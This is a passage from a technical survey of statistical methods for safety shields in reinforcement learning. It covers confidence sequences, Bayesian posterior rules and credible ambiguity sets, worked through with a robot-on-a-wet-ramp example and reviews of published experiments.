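A shield that updates on a schedule can divide δ among the updates. For example, the *i*-th update can have an error probability of δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)), giving δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. Reinforcement-learning theory has long divided error probability in this way. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) presents an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible MDPs whose margins contain the logarithm of *t*/δ, where *t* is the number of steps so far. A union bound over every possible number of visits limits the chance that the true MDP is outside the set at step *t* to δ/(15*t*⁶), and these chances add up to less than δ over an endless run. The algorithm is not a shield, because it plans with the most rewarding model in its set, while a robust shield plans with the most dangerous one.

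The share of δ assigned to each update has to shrink at a rate that suits the spacing of the updates. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the updates are evenly spaced and the share shrinks by a constant factor each time, the intervals never narrow to zero. For example, if an action gets 100 new trials between updates and the shield halves the share each time, Hoeffding's margin levels off at $\sqrt{\ln 2/200}$, or 5.9 percentage points. With θ at 5 percent, the shield could never permit the action, even if no accident ever happened.

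Spacing the looks further and further apart works better, for instance at 100, 200, 400 and 800 trials. If the *i*-th look uses δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)), a clean record passes at the first look, after 100 trials, although 72 would have been enough. That is sooner than with the mixture, which needs 158 trials, but a record that becomes good enough at 201 trials cannot pass until 400.

**Stitching** fills these gaps. It divides time into periods that grow by a constant factor and gives each period a share of δ. Within a period, it applies Ville's inequality to a martingale tuned to sample sizes of about that length, so that the bound holds at every trial in between. After *n* trials, the number of periods is proportional to ln *n*, and dividing δ among them adds only a term of order ln ln *n* to the bound. The margin is then proportional to

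$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

No confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate than √(ln ln *n* / *n*) because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency does stray that far from the true probability. Intervals from a union bound over every trial shrink more slowly, with ln *n* in place of ln ln *n*.

**Betting** sequences come from a gambler who adjusts the stakes as the trials go on. In the Hoeffding version, the gambler picks a stake λ*ᵢ* before trial *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise. The interval is

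$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i x_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \;\pm\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta) + \sum_i \lambda_i^2/8}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

If every stake equals $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/m}$, the margin after the planned *m* trials is exactly Hoeffding's. The interval remains valid at other sample sizes, and after *m*/4 or 4*m* trials its margin is only 25 percent wider than Hoeffding's at the same sample size. In a very long run the margin levels off at an eighth of the stake, so the version for open-ended runs makes the stakes smaller over time. A Bernstein version also uses the observed variance, which helps with rare accidents because an event that almost never happens has a small variance.

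### Bounding a whole distribution

If an action has fifty possible next states, separate confidence sequences for their probabilities would have to split the action's error budget fifty ways. Kueffner and colleagues also apply the gambling argument to the whole distribution at once. The gambler announces a probability for every next state, and after each trial the capital is multiplied by the announced probability of the state that occurred, divided by its probability under a candidate distribution *Q*. If *Q* is the true distribution, the expected factor is again 1, so Ville's inequality gives a confidence sequence for the whole distribution without splitting the error budget among the next states.

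The resulting set has a curved boundary, so the simple method of filling up the riskiest states first doesn't work. The worst case is still easy to compute when every next state has occurred at least once. If $N(s')$ is the number of times the action led to *s′* and $R(s')$ is the later risk there, the worst distribution is proportional to

$$\frac{N(s')}{\eta - R(s')},$$

where η is a number larger than every risk. As η approaches the largest risk, more probability moves to the most dangerous state. A search over η alone finds the point where the gambler's capital is exactly 1/δ. For next states that have not yet occurred, the method puts the probability left over by the others on the riskiest one.

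In one variant, the gambler announces the frequencies observed so far instead of a mixture. If no slip has occurred yet, the formula taken literally gives a slip probability of zero, so the first slip reduces the capital against every candidate to zero. The sets are still valid, but from then on they exclude nothing, which is a problem for shields. This variant did well in the experiments of Kueffner and colleagues, so their software presumably avoids the problem.

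### The saving in samples

Kueffner and colleagues developed these methods for statistical model checking, where the task is to find the best achievable probability of reaching a goal in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The usual procedure collects samples, computes intervals, solves the interval MDP and repeats until the answer is precise enough. Most of the earlier work they examined uses the full δ in every round, which invalidates its proofs. They found only one earlier method that divides δ over the rounds, and a bug in its published code prevented it from doing so properly.

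They couldn't find a case where the existing implementations based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because the inequality is so conservative. There is less reason to rely on that slack in a shield, because a shield stops blocking when its interval looks favourable, and that depends directly on the results. The model checker stops when its interval is narrow, and the width of a single Hoeffding interval depends almost entirely on the number of trials. With Clopper-Pearson limits, which have little slack, checking the results three times was enough to nearly double the error rate on the ramp.

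Their tool also divides δ differently from earlier methods, which split it over rounds and then over state-action pairs. It gives each pair a fixed share and runs a separate confidence sequence on the outcomes observed there. This works because, in an MDP, the outcomes of an action in a state are independent draws from one distribution, regardless of how the agent reached that state. The bounds for a rarely visited pair therefore don't widen while the agent visits other pairs, and the tool can update its answer after every sample.

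The team compared 20 methods on benchmark models that include communication protocols, a Pac-Man game and a slippery evasion task, with between 62 and about 345,000 states. They ran each method ten times per model, with a two-minute time limit, and counted the samples needed to reach a required precision at 90 or 99 percent confidence. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. If a method ran out of time, they assigned it twice the worst sample count.

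| Method | Score (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence for the whole distribution | 1.3 |
| Uniform mixture for each transition | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on a widening schedule, updated per pair | 1.6 |
| Stitched Bernstein | 2.0 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | 2.2 |
| Best method using separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Betting Hoeffding | 11 |
| Corrected version of the earlier sound method | 50 |

The reported 50-fold saving in the last row compares the earlier method with whichever method did best on each model. Compared with the best single method, the saving is about 38-fold. Confidence sequences account for only part of the saving. Clopper-Pearson intervals on a widening schedule scored 1.6, so replacing them with the best confidence sequence saved about a fifth of the samples. The earlier method used Hoeffding's inequality and waited much longer before first looking at the data. In the evasion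 task, which has 613 states, it needed about 10 million samples, compared with about 500,000 for the scheduled Clopper-Pearson intervals and about 320,000 for the sequence for the whole distribution.

In separate tests on single distributions, the sequence for the whole distribution was sometimes even narrower than the result of Clopper-Pearson intervals computed once with the full δ. The Clopper-Pearson intervals bound each probability separately, while the sequence bounds the final value directly. When an action has many next states, bounding the value directly can narrow the result by more than allowing unlimited looks at the data widens it.

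The algorithm deliberately explores unsafe states, choosing the actions that look most promising for the property under study, so it is not a shield. Two brief, narrow literature searches found no published shield based on confidence sequences, but they could easily have missed one. Building such a shield seems to require no new mathematics, because the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is safe for any ambiguity sets that contain the true model.

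### From correct sets to a safe run

Suppose a shield of that kind uses confidence sequences, with δ divided over all state-action pairs. At the start of each episode, it computes its sets from all the data so far and keeps its rules fixed until the episode ends. Keeping them fixed matters because loosening a shield mid-episode can break the limit even when every probability is known, as Heck and colleagues showed.

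Let $G_i$ be the event that the sets at the start of episode *i* contain the true model, and $V_i$ the event that the episode has a violation. For any history in which the sets are correct, the violation budgets keep the probability of a violation within θ, whatever policy the agent follows behind the shield. Therefore

$$\Pr(V_i) \;\le\; \Pr(V_i \cap G_i) + \Pr(\text{not } G_i) \;\le\; \theta + \delta.$$

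Adding up the first term over *N* episodes gives a bound for the whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of violations while the sets are correct}\big] \;\le\; N\theta.$$

With θ = 1 percent and 1,000 episodes, this allows about ten violations on average. The chance of a violation is at most 1 percent in each episode, whatever happened in earlier ones, so the total is at most 15 with a probability of about 95 percent. If the chance were exactly 1 percent in every episode, the probability of a run without violations would be about 0.004 percent.

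To keep the chance of any violation in the whole run to 5 percent while the sets are correct, the engineer could set θ to 0.005 percent per episode. But for a ramp that the robot crosses once per episode, the uniform mixture needs about 313,000 clean trials to establish a limit that low, compared with 984 for a limit of 1 percent.

If the sets are wrong, the bound no longer applies to the rest of the run, and in the worst case every episode could have a violation. When such runs are included, the expected number of violations in 1,000 episodes can be as high as about 60 with δ = 5 percent, compared with 11 with δ = 0.1 percent. The smaller δ requires fairly few extra trials, raising the number of clean trials needed for the 1 percent limit from 984 to 1,409.

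A confidence sequence also lets the shield intersect each new set with all the earlier ones. If the true model is in every set, it is also in their intersection. This intersection can only shrink, so the worst-case risk of an action never rises and the shield never has to withdraw a permission. The disadvantage is that a low upper limit from a lucky period stays in force even if many slips follow. If the intersection becomes empty, either one of the sets excluded the true model or the probabilities have changed.

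The bound applies only once there is enough data for a shield to exist, so the first data must come from a simulator, supervised trials or a policy already known to be safe. The bound also doesn't cover episodes in which the agent sometimes ignores the shield, as the agent in Brorholt and colleagues' system does when exploring.

### Fresh data for every new shield

Another way to update a shield is to test each new version on data that was not used to build it. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do this for environments with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They assume that the transition probabilities are an unknown linear combination of known features, so data from one state also gives information about others.

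Their shield is based on a region of states. From every state in the region, some policy must be able to keep the agent inside for a given number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. The designer supplies a small initial region already known to be safe. In each round, the agent explores under the current shield to collect "grow" data, which the algorithm uses to propose a new region. The algorithm then tests the proposal once on a separate "certification" dataset. If the proposal passes, the algorithm updates the shield to use the new region and the safe actions computed from the certification data.

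Because the certification data do not influence the choice of region, the algorithm can try thousands of candidates in the grow phase and keep the best. The same separation can save trials in a finite MDP. If exploration narrows 400 risky actions down to ten that look useful, the certification test has to divide δ only ten ways. Each of the ten then needs 104 clean trials instead of 176, not counting the trials used for exploration.

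Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the expected value of one particular function at each step of the backward recursion, whereas a confidence set for the transition probabilities covers every risk calculation made from it. If the same data determined both the function and the estimate, errors in the two could reinforce each other. Their theory therefore requires a separate dataset for each backward step, as well as separate grow and certification data.

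Collecting the certification data safely is harder. Hashimoto and colleagues require fresh resets and a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the current shield or on what the agent has learned. A policy that stays within the initial region would be safe, but it would reveal little about the states the new region adds. Their requirement may be stricter than necessary, because a policy chosen from the grow data is also fixed once those data are complete. Running it still produces new random transitions, so a guarantee conditional on the grow data should remain valid. They don't work out this variant.

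The experiments tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used 30 random seeds for each of two learning algorithms. With each algorithm, the shield raised the number of runs without any unsafe step from 9 to 30 out of 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. These results provide little evidence about the probabilistic guarantee, because the car's motion in this task has no randomness and the implementation used a hand-tuned confidence parameter instead of the theoretical one.

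The certificate also covers only one round. The method divides the permitted error δ among the backward steps of a certification, but the next round starts with the full δ again. After *m* rounds, the chance that at least one accepted region is wrong could be as high as *m*δ, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave how to account for repeated updates to future work. Giving round *i* an error probability of δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)) would keep the total within δ, but it would require more data. If the ramp had to pass in each of ten rounds on fresh data, this rule would require 1,224 clean trials in total, while a confidence sequence that keeps all its data needs 158 for any number of updates.

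## The Bayesian case: shields that act on the posterior probability of harm

Suppose the engineer has 40 clean trials of the wet ramp and must decide whether the robot crosses tonight, with no time for more trials. With θ and δ at 5 percent, 40 trials are too few for the fixed-sample test, so a frequentist shield blocks the crossing. The engineer can compute a 95 percent upper limit of 7.2 percent on the slip probability, but the 95 percent describes how reliably the procedure produces valid limits over repeated use, while the engineer has to decide about this particular ramp.

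A Bayesian can give a probability for this ramp. With a uniform prior, which treats every slip probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the next crossing has a 2.4 percent chance of ending in a slip, and there is a 12 percent chance that the ramp's slip rate is above 5 percent. If a slip costs $10,000 and a detour costs $500, crossing has an expected cost of about $240, so the robot should cross. If the engineer also knows how often robots slip on similar ramps, the prior can include that knowledge. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) defines confidence in a specification as its posterior probability for similar reasons. This definition makes the uncertainty explicit and combines new measurements with what the engineer already knows.

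### Dirichlet priors and counts

For an action with several possible next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It has a positive number $\alpha(s')$ for each next state, which works like a count of imaginary earlier observations, and its density is proportional to $\prod_{s'} P(s')^{\alpha(s')-1}$. When the agent observes a transition to *s′*, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $P(s')$, which raises one exponent by one. The whole update therefore consists of adding 1 to $\alpha(s')$. If the action has led to *s′* $N(s')$ times in *n* trials, and the imaginary counts add up to $\alpha_0$, the posterior mean and variance of $P(s')$ are

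$$m(s') = \frac{\alpha(s') + N(s')}{\alpha_0 + n}, \qquad \frac{m(s')\,(1-m(s'))}{\alpha_0+n+1}.$$

With two outcomes, the Dirichlet is a beta distribution, and the uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary observation of each outcome. After *k* slips in *n* crossings, the posterior mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same probability that the gambler in the previous section gave for the next trial.

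### Three rules for one action

A shield can compare the **posterior mean risk** with θ. After *n* trials on the ramp with no slips, this mean is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to 5 percent after 18 trials. The shield can instead use an **upper posterior quantile**, the value *U* that the risk stays below with posterior probability 1 − δ. For the same *n* trials, *U* solves $(1-U)^{n+1} = \delta$ and falls below 5 percent after 58 trials. A third option is the **exceedance probability**, the posterior probability that the risk is above θ. It equals $(1-\theta)^{n+1}$ and also falls below 5 percent after 58 trials.

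| Clean trials | Posterior mean risk | 95 percent upper quantile | Probability that the risk exceeds 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.0% | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| 58 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The quantile and exceedance rules permit the same actions if they use the same θ and δ, because the upper quantile is at most θ exactly when the exceedance probability is at most δ. An engineer can read the quantile as a slip rate and the exceedance probability as the chance that the true slip rate is above θ.

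The posterior mean is instead the probability that the next crossing ends in a slip, averaged over safe and dangerous ramps according to their posterior probability. This is all the engineer needs for a single crossing, because the chance of a slip is 5 percent whether the slip rate is known to be exactly 5 percent or is uncertain with a mean of 5 percent. Over a thousand crossings, the robot should expect 50 slips on average in both cases. But if the 5 percent mean is based on only 18 clean trials, there is a 14 percent chance that the slip rate is above 10 percent, in which case the robot should expect more than 100 slips. If θ is meant to limit the slip rate of this particular ramp, the shield needs the quantile or the exceedance probability.

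On the ramp, the Bayesian quantile rule requires 58 trials and the frequentist test requires 59. Their beta distributions differ only in the second parameter, which is *n* − *k* for Clopper-Pearson and *n* − *k* + 1 for the uniform prior. The two methods differ more when the engineer has prior knowledge or when many uncertain probabilities combine into one risk.

### From single transitions to a whole run

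The risk of a run with many steps depends on many transition probabilities, and its posterior rarely has a simple formula, but a shield can approximate the posterior by sampling. The shield first fixes a fallback policy for the agent to follow after the action under test. It then repeatedly draws a complete model from the posterior, with one distribution for every state-action pair, and computes the risk of the action in that model. With ten thousand draws, for example, the average of the computed risks estimates the posterior mean risk, their 95th percentile estimates the upper quantile, and the share of them above θ estimates the exceedance probability. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes a similar use of Dirichlet posteriors to find the probability that a given policy is optimal.

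If a route crosses ten different ramps, each with 200 clean trials and a uniform prior, the posterior mean risk of the route is 4.8 percent, the 95 percent quantile is 7.5 percent, and the probability that the risk exceeds 5 percent is 42 percent. A robust shield that divides δ among the ten ramps and sets each ramp's risk to its Clopper-Pearson upper limit computes a route risk of 23 percent. The posterior quantile is lower mainly because the ten ramps are unlikely to all be near their limits at once.

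A shield can save computation by averaging the transition probabilities first and computing the risk in that single mean model. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this can fail by giving two equally probable MDPs in which a policy is unsafe, although it is safe in their average. Suppose a robot is behind a door that either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the mean model, each push works half the time, so the robot has a 99.9 percent chance of getting out within ten pushes. In fact, it has a 50 percent chance of staying trapped. A sampling shield makes the same mistake if it draws a new model at every step of a run.

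The fallback policy must also be the same in every sampled model. In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent can always get home, but the way back is up in one MDP and left in the other. A shield that picks the best way back separately in each sample would classify the trip as safe, even though the agent doesn't know which way to go.

Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as safe if the agent could return home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the posterior. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely. Their algorithm therefore works in the mean model but subtracts a penalty from the safety value at every step:

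$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m(s') - P(s')\big)\big].$$

The penalty is zero when the engineer knows the probabilities and grows with the spread of the posterior. The result is provably never higher than the true average, so the correction is safe, but it can be very pessimistic. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per push, which gives a chance of escape of zero instead of the true 50 percent.

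*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) first computes the set of parameter values for which the system satisfies the specification, then collects data and computes how much posterior probability lies in that set. This avoids solving a new model for every draw from the posterior.

### Safe padding

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes a shield for an agent that has no given model of how reliably its moves work and can observe unsafe states only within a fixed distance. One learner is trained to maximize reward, and a second restricts it to a "safe padding", a set of states and actions that grows with experience. The second learner estimates each action's risk within the visible area, assuming the most dangerous actions follow, and blocks any action whose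 estimated risk reaches a critical probability.

The paper describes the agent's knowledge as Dirichlet distributions, but the shield uses only a point estimate. After one trial of an action, the update sets the estimated probability of the observed outcome to 1, so a single trial without an accident sets the estimated probability of an accident to 0. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over five next states, the same trial would give the observed outcome a probability of one third.

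A schedule instead makes the shield cautious when data are sparse. In a new state, the shield allows only the action with the lowest estimated risk, and it estimates that risk as far ahead as the agent can observe. As visits to the state accumulate, it allows more actions and shortens its horizon, eventually to one step. Shortening the horizon is hard to justify, because a danger several steps away is outside a one-step horizon however often the agent has visited the state.

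Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the shield on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. The agent must cross a bridge between unsafe cells, and 15 percent of its moves take it to a random neighbouring cell. Without the padding, the agent ended 36.5 percent of 500 episodes in an unsafe state. With the padding, it never did, and training converged after 170 episodes instead of 500. The critical probability was 0.82, so the threshold blocked only actions that were almost sure to cause harm. Most of the protection must have come from the schedule and from a penalty on risk when choosing actions.

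In a Pac-Man game with over 80,000 states, the padding reduced the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.7 to 10.8 percent. The paper also reports that the first win without the padding took 80,000 episodes, which is hard to reconcile with a 47 percent success rate over 20,000 episodes.

The theory shows that the reward-seeking learner converges if the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, but it gives no limit on violations during learning. Heck and colleagues point out that such approaches would need formal guarantees on the accuracy of the learned model before a shield could make safety provable.

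### Using the spread of the posterior

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the full Dirichlet posterior for every state-action pair. They compute the expected risk $\bar R$ of an action over the next few steps from the posterior means, assuming that the agent continues with the actions that look safest. To approximate the variance *V* of that risk, they measure how much the risk changes with each transition probability and combine these sensitivities with the Dirichlet covariances:

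$$V = \sum_{s,a} g_{s,a}^{\top}\, \Sigma_{s,a}\, g_{s,a},$$

where $g_{s,a}$ holds the sensitivities for one state-action pair and $\Sigma_{s,a}$ the posterior covariances of its probabilities. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds one tail of any distribution with a given mean and variance, then gives an upper bound on the risk at confidence *C*:

$$\Phi = \bar R + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

The shield permits an action if Φ is at most a limit Φ_max, which has the role of θ. If no action passes, it allows only the one with the lowest expected risk.

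Cantelli's inequality is looser than the exact quantile because it holds for distributions of any shape. At *C* = 0.95 it adds 4.36 standard deviations to the mean, and the ramp needs 105 clean trials instead of the 58 needed with the exact quantile. But Mitta and colleagues lower *C* towards zero as the agent revisits a state. At *C* = 0.5 the ramp needs 38 trials, and at *C* = 0 it needs 18, the same as under the mean rule. Because the schedule counts visits to the state rather than trials of the action, the shield may judge an action that the agent has hardly tried in a familiar state by little more than its posterior mean.

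They tested the method on a similar bridge task in which 4 percent of moves slip. The agent looked two steps ahead, and each result is an average over ten agents. The three priors differ in the probability they initially assign to a slip into one particular neighbouring cell, for which the true probability is 1 percent.

| Prior probability of that slip | Φ_max | Episodes with a successful crossing | Episodes ending in an unsafe state |
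|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (uniform prior) | 0.33 | 80.9% | 10.8% |
| 20% (uniform prior) | 0.01 | 33.7% | 27.9% |
| 6.25% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 6.4% |
| 6.25% | 0.01 | 76.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% (accurate prior) | 0.01 | 81.5% | 2.9% |
| 1% (accurate prior) | 0.0033 | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| Q-learning with a penalty, no shield | – | 27.6% | 66.0% |

The second and last rows each cover 1,500 episodes, and the others cover 500. At Φ_max = 0.01, the accurate prior led to more accidents than the one that overestimated slips, because it correctly let the agent walk next to unsafe cells. A crossing takes at least 22 moves, so a limit on the two-step risk of each move permits a higher risk over a whole episode. Overestimating slips was a disadvantage in a version with nine actions instead of five. In that version, with the middle prior and the same limit, the agent crossed successfully in only 3.5 percent of episodes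 and ended in an unsafe state in 2.9 percent.

The uniform prior failed with the strict limit because no action near an unsafe cell could pass. The shield then allowed only the actions with the lowest expected risk. The agent picked an action at random, and if nothing bad happened, that action now had the lowest expected risk and was the only one allowed. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay in the same cell until it slipped off.

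Mitta and colleagues also report fewer failures in Pac-Man when the agent looks three steps ahead instead of two, 68 compared with 77. Each run had one agent and stopped once more than 75 percent of its episodes had been successful, so both ended with a failure rate just under 25 percent. The agent with the longer horizon only reached that point sooner, after 275 episodes instead of 311. Q-learning without the shield never won in 1,500 episodes.

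They describe violations as bounded at any point during learning, but their theorem covers only the limit of unlimited data. It states that the error of the estimated risk, divided by its estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. A shield that keeps blocking an action prevents the agent from meeting this condition. Given the prior, the Bayesian statement behind Φ would hold after any number of trials if $\bar R$ and *V* were the exact posterior mean and variance, but both are approximations.

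### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods use parts of this design. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the caution to rewards. On average, its method underestimates a policy's value, by an amount that grows with the chosen risk aversion and shrinks with more data. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates a posterior over the transition probabilities in stages and optimises a two-layer measure of risk at each stage. Both methods change what the agent optimises instead of blocking actions.

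In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) block actions in bridge-crossing and Pac-Man tasks, but they do not keep a posterior. Their model-based shield uses observed frequencies, and its guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair. For 400 states, five actions, a horizon of ten steps, a tolerance of 1 percent and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about four billion visits per pair, ignoring constants. Clopper-Pearson intervals need far fewer visits, but the size of this requirement supports the Bayesian objection that an agent often has to act long before a frequentist theorem applies.

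Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to the sampling idea in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They search for a policy that satisfies a cost limit in every model in a sampled set. If the models were drawn independently from a posterior, this would be a strict form of the exceedance rule. A policy with a 5 percent posterior probability of breaking the limit would pass in all of 59 samples only 4.8 percent of the time. Their guarantee relies on a known bound on how far the true dynamics can be from a prior model, not on posterior probability. They also observe that without prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe.

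### Where the prior comes from

As Meggendorfer and colleagues objected, a prior can be hard to justify, and the choice certainly matters on the ramp, where δ and θ are again 5 percent:

| Prior | Clean trials, mean rule | Clean trials, quantile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 18 | 58 |
| Uniform plus one imaginary slip | 37 | 91 |
| Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49 | 0 | 10 |

Using a uniform prior everywhere does not solve the problem. Before any trials, ten independent uniform priors imply a 99.9 percent chance of at least one slip on a route over ten ramps, and few engineers would consider that a neutral assumption.

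Bayesians reply that a shield is for a particular system, and the engineer can often base its prior on evidence. The prior in the last row of the table could come from records of earlier ramps whose slip rates averaged 2 percent, with about 8 percent of the ramps above 5 percent. With a **hierarchical prior**, the engineer estimates such a distribution instead of assuming it. The engineer treats each ramp's slip rate as a draw from a common distribution with unknown parameters, puts a prior on those parameters, and updates the rates and parameters together. If the earlier ramps are few or very different, the prior for the new ramp stays wide, and the shield requires more trials.

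Sharing information in this way also helps within one environment. If each state-action pair has a separate Dirichlet prior, the agent learns nothing about one icy cell by trying another. Moldovan and Abbeel allow the uncertain probabilities to be correlated, which they consider essential to safe exploration because the agent must learn about dangerous actions before trying them. A frequentist can also share data between cells by assuming that they have the same slip probability. A hierarchical prior lets the data determine how similar the cells are, but it still assumes that the new cell comes from the same population as the others. That assumption fails if the earlier ramps were all indoors and the new one is outside in the rain, and ten clean trials are then not enough.

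## Credible ambiguity sets and the percentile criterion

When the fallback policy is fixed, a shield can estimate the posterior distribution of its risk by drawing models and computing the risk in each. Choosing the best policy is harder. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this choice for an agent that wants a high return, meaning a high expected total reward. Let ρ(π, *P*) be the return of policy π in an environment with transition probabilities *P*. Under the **percentile criterion**, the engineer looks for the policy π with the largest number *y* that satisfies

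$$\Pr_P\big(\rho(\pi, P) \ge y \;\big|\; \text{data}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With δ at 5 percent, *y* is the return that the policy reaches in 95 percent of the possible environments, weighted by their posterior probability. In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk. A δ of zero gives the worst case, and a δ of one half gives the median. The criterion covers only epistemic uncertainty. ρ is an average over individual runs, so a policy with a high *y* can still have bad runs.

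Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. In an ordinary MDP, the backward calculation works because the agent can pick the best action in each state separately. It can't do this when optimizing a quantile over models, because how much an uncertain risk in one state lowers the quantile depends on the uncertain risks everywhere else on the route. The best choice in one state therefore depends on the choices in all the others.

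### A lower bound from credible sets

Solving a robust MDP is a quick way to compute a lower bound on the optimum. The engineer builds ambiguity sets that together contain the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Robust value iteration then finds the policy with the best worst-case return over these sets. If the true model is in the sets, this policy's true return is at least its worst-case return. The worst-case return therefore satisfies the condition on *y*, so it is at most the best possible *y*. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) proves this for credible sets of any shape.

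The bound can be loose. On the route over ten ramps, the posterior quantile of the risk was 7.5 percent, while a robust shield with Clopper-Pearson limits gave 23 percent. A robust MDP with a separate credible limit for each ramp also gives 23 percent, so replacing the joint posterior with separate sets removes the Bayesian advantage.

### The smallest credible ball

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe a general way to build credible sets for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. For each state-action pair, their algorithm draws many distributions over next states from the posterior and takes the average as the centre $\bar p$. It then measures how far each draw is from the centre, using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The radius is the smallest ψ for which

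$$\Pr\big(\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \bar p\,\|_1 > \psi \;\big|\; \text{data}\big) < \frac{\delta}{SA},$$

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. By the union bound over all *SA* pairs, the balls together contain the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The method works for any posterior that a computer can sample, including hierarchical ones.

The number of draws matters. One of their test problems has 20 states and two actions, so with δ = 0.05 the radius must exclude about one draw in 800. They use 1,000 draws per pair, so the one or two most distant draws determine the radius.

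Petrik and Russel compare this set with a frequentist L1 ball around the observed frequencies. From *n* trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives it the radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

Let $\hat v^\pi$ be the worst-case value of a policy π over the sets and $v^\pi$ its true value. For the Hoeffding sets, they prove

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big(\hat v^\pi \le v^\pi \text{ for all } \pi \;\big|\; P\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

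and for the credible sets,

$$\Pr_{P}\big(\hat v^\pi \le v^\pi \text{ for all } \pi \;\big|\; \text{data}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Both theorems bound the probability of the same event, and their proofs are almost identical. The theorem for Hoeffding sets holds the environment fixed, while the one for credible sets holds the dataset fixed. In both, "for all π" is part of the event, so the probability bound applies to the estimates for all policies being safe simultaneously.

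### Ten observed transitions

Petrik and Russel illustrate the sets with an action that can lead to three states. In ten trials it led to the first state three times, to the second twice and to the third five times. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 4, 3 and 6. If this one action can use all of δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding radius is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}\ln\tfrac{8}{0.1}} \approx 0.94.$$

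An L1 distance of 0.94 lets 47 percentage points of probability move from one state to another. The Hoeffding ball therefore contains distributions that give the third state a probability anywhere from 3 to 97 percent, even though it occurred in five of ten trials. The credible radius, computed numerically from the posterior, is about 0.51, and the range for the third state shrinks to between 21 and 71 percent.

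Only part of this improvement comes from Bayesian reasoning. Clopper-Pearson intervals that divide the same δ among the three next states put the third state between 17 and 83 percent, which closes about two thirds of the gap without a prior. Much of the Hoeffding ball's width therefore comes from a loose inequality. The inequality gets looser with more states, because its factor 2^*S* counts every possible group of next states. For a given radius, the number of trials needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to *S*. The number of pairs also grows with *S*, so the whole dataset has to grow roughly as the square of *S*.

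### Sets that are safe for one value function

A credible set contains the true model with high probability, but a safe estimate doesn't require that. A value function *v* assigns each next state the return that the agent can expect from there. Petrik and Russel show that the estimate $\hat v$ for a policy is safe if, for each state *s* and the action *a* that the policy takes there,

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat v(s').$$

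The ambiguity set must contain some distribution that is at least as bad as the true one when measured with $\hat v$, but it can exclude the true distribution.

In the three-state example, suppose only the third state has value, with *v* = (0, 0, 1). The expected value is then the probability of the third state, which is above 28.8 percent with posterior probability 90 percent. The set containing only the distribution (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) gives an estimate of 0.28, which is safe at the 90 percent level even though the set has zero posterior probability of containing the true distribution. The credible ball includes distributions in which the third state's probability is as low as 21 percent, so its estimate is lower than necessary.

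The single-member set is unreliable for other value functions. If only the first state has any value, the set gives an estimate of 0.40, but the posterior probability that the true value is at least 0.40 is only 23 percent.

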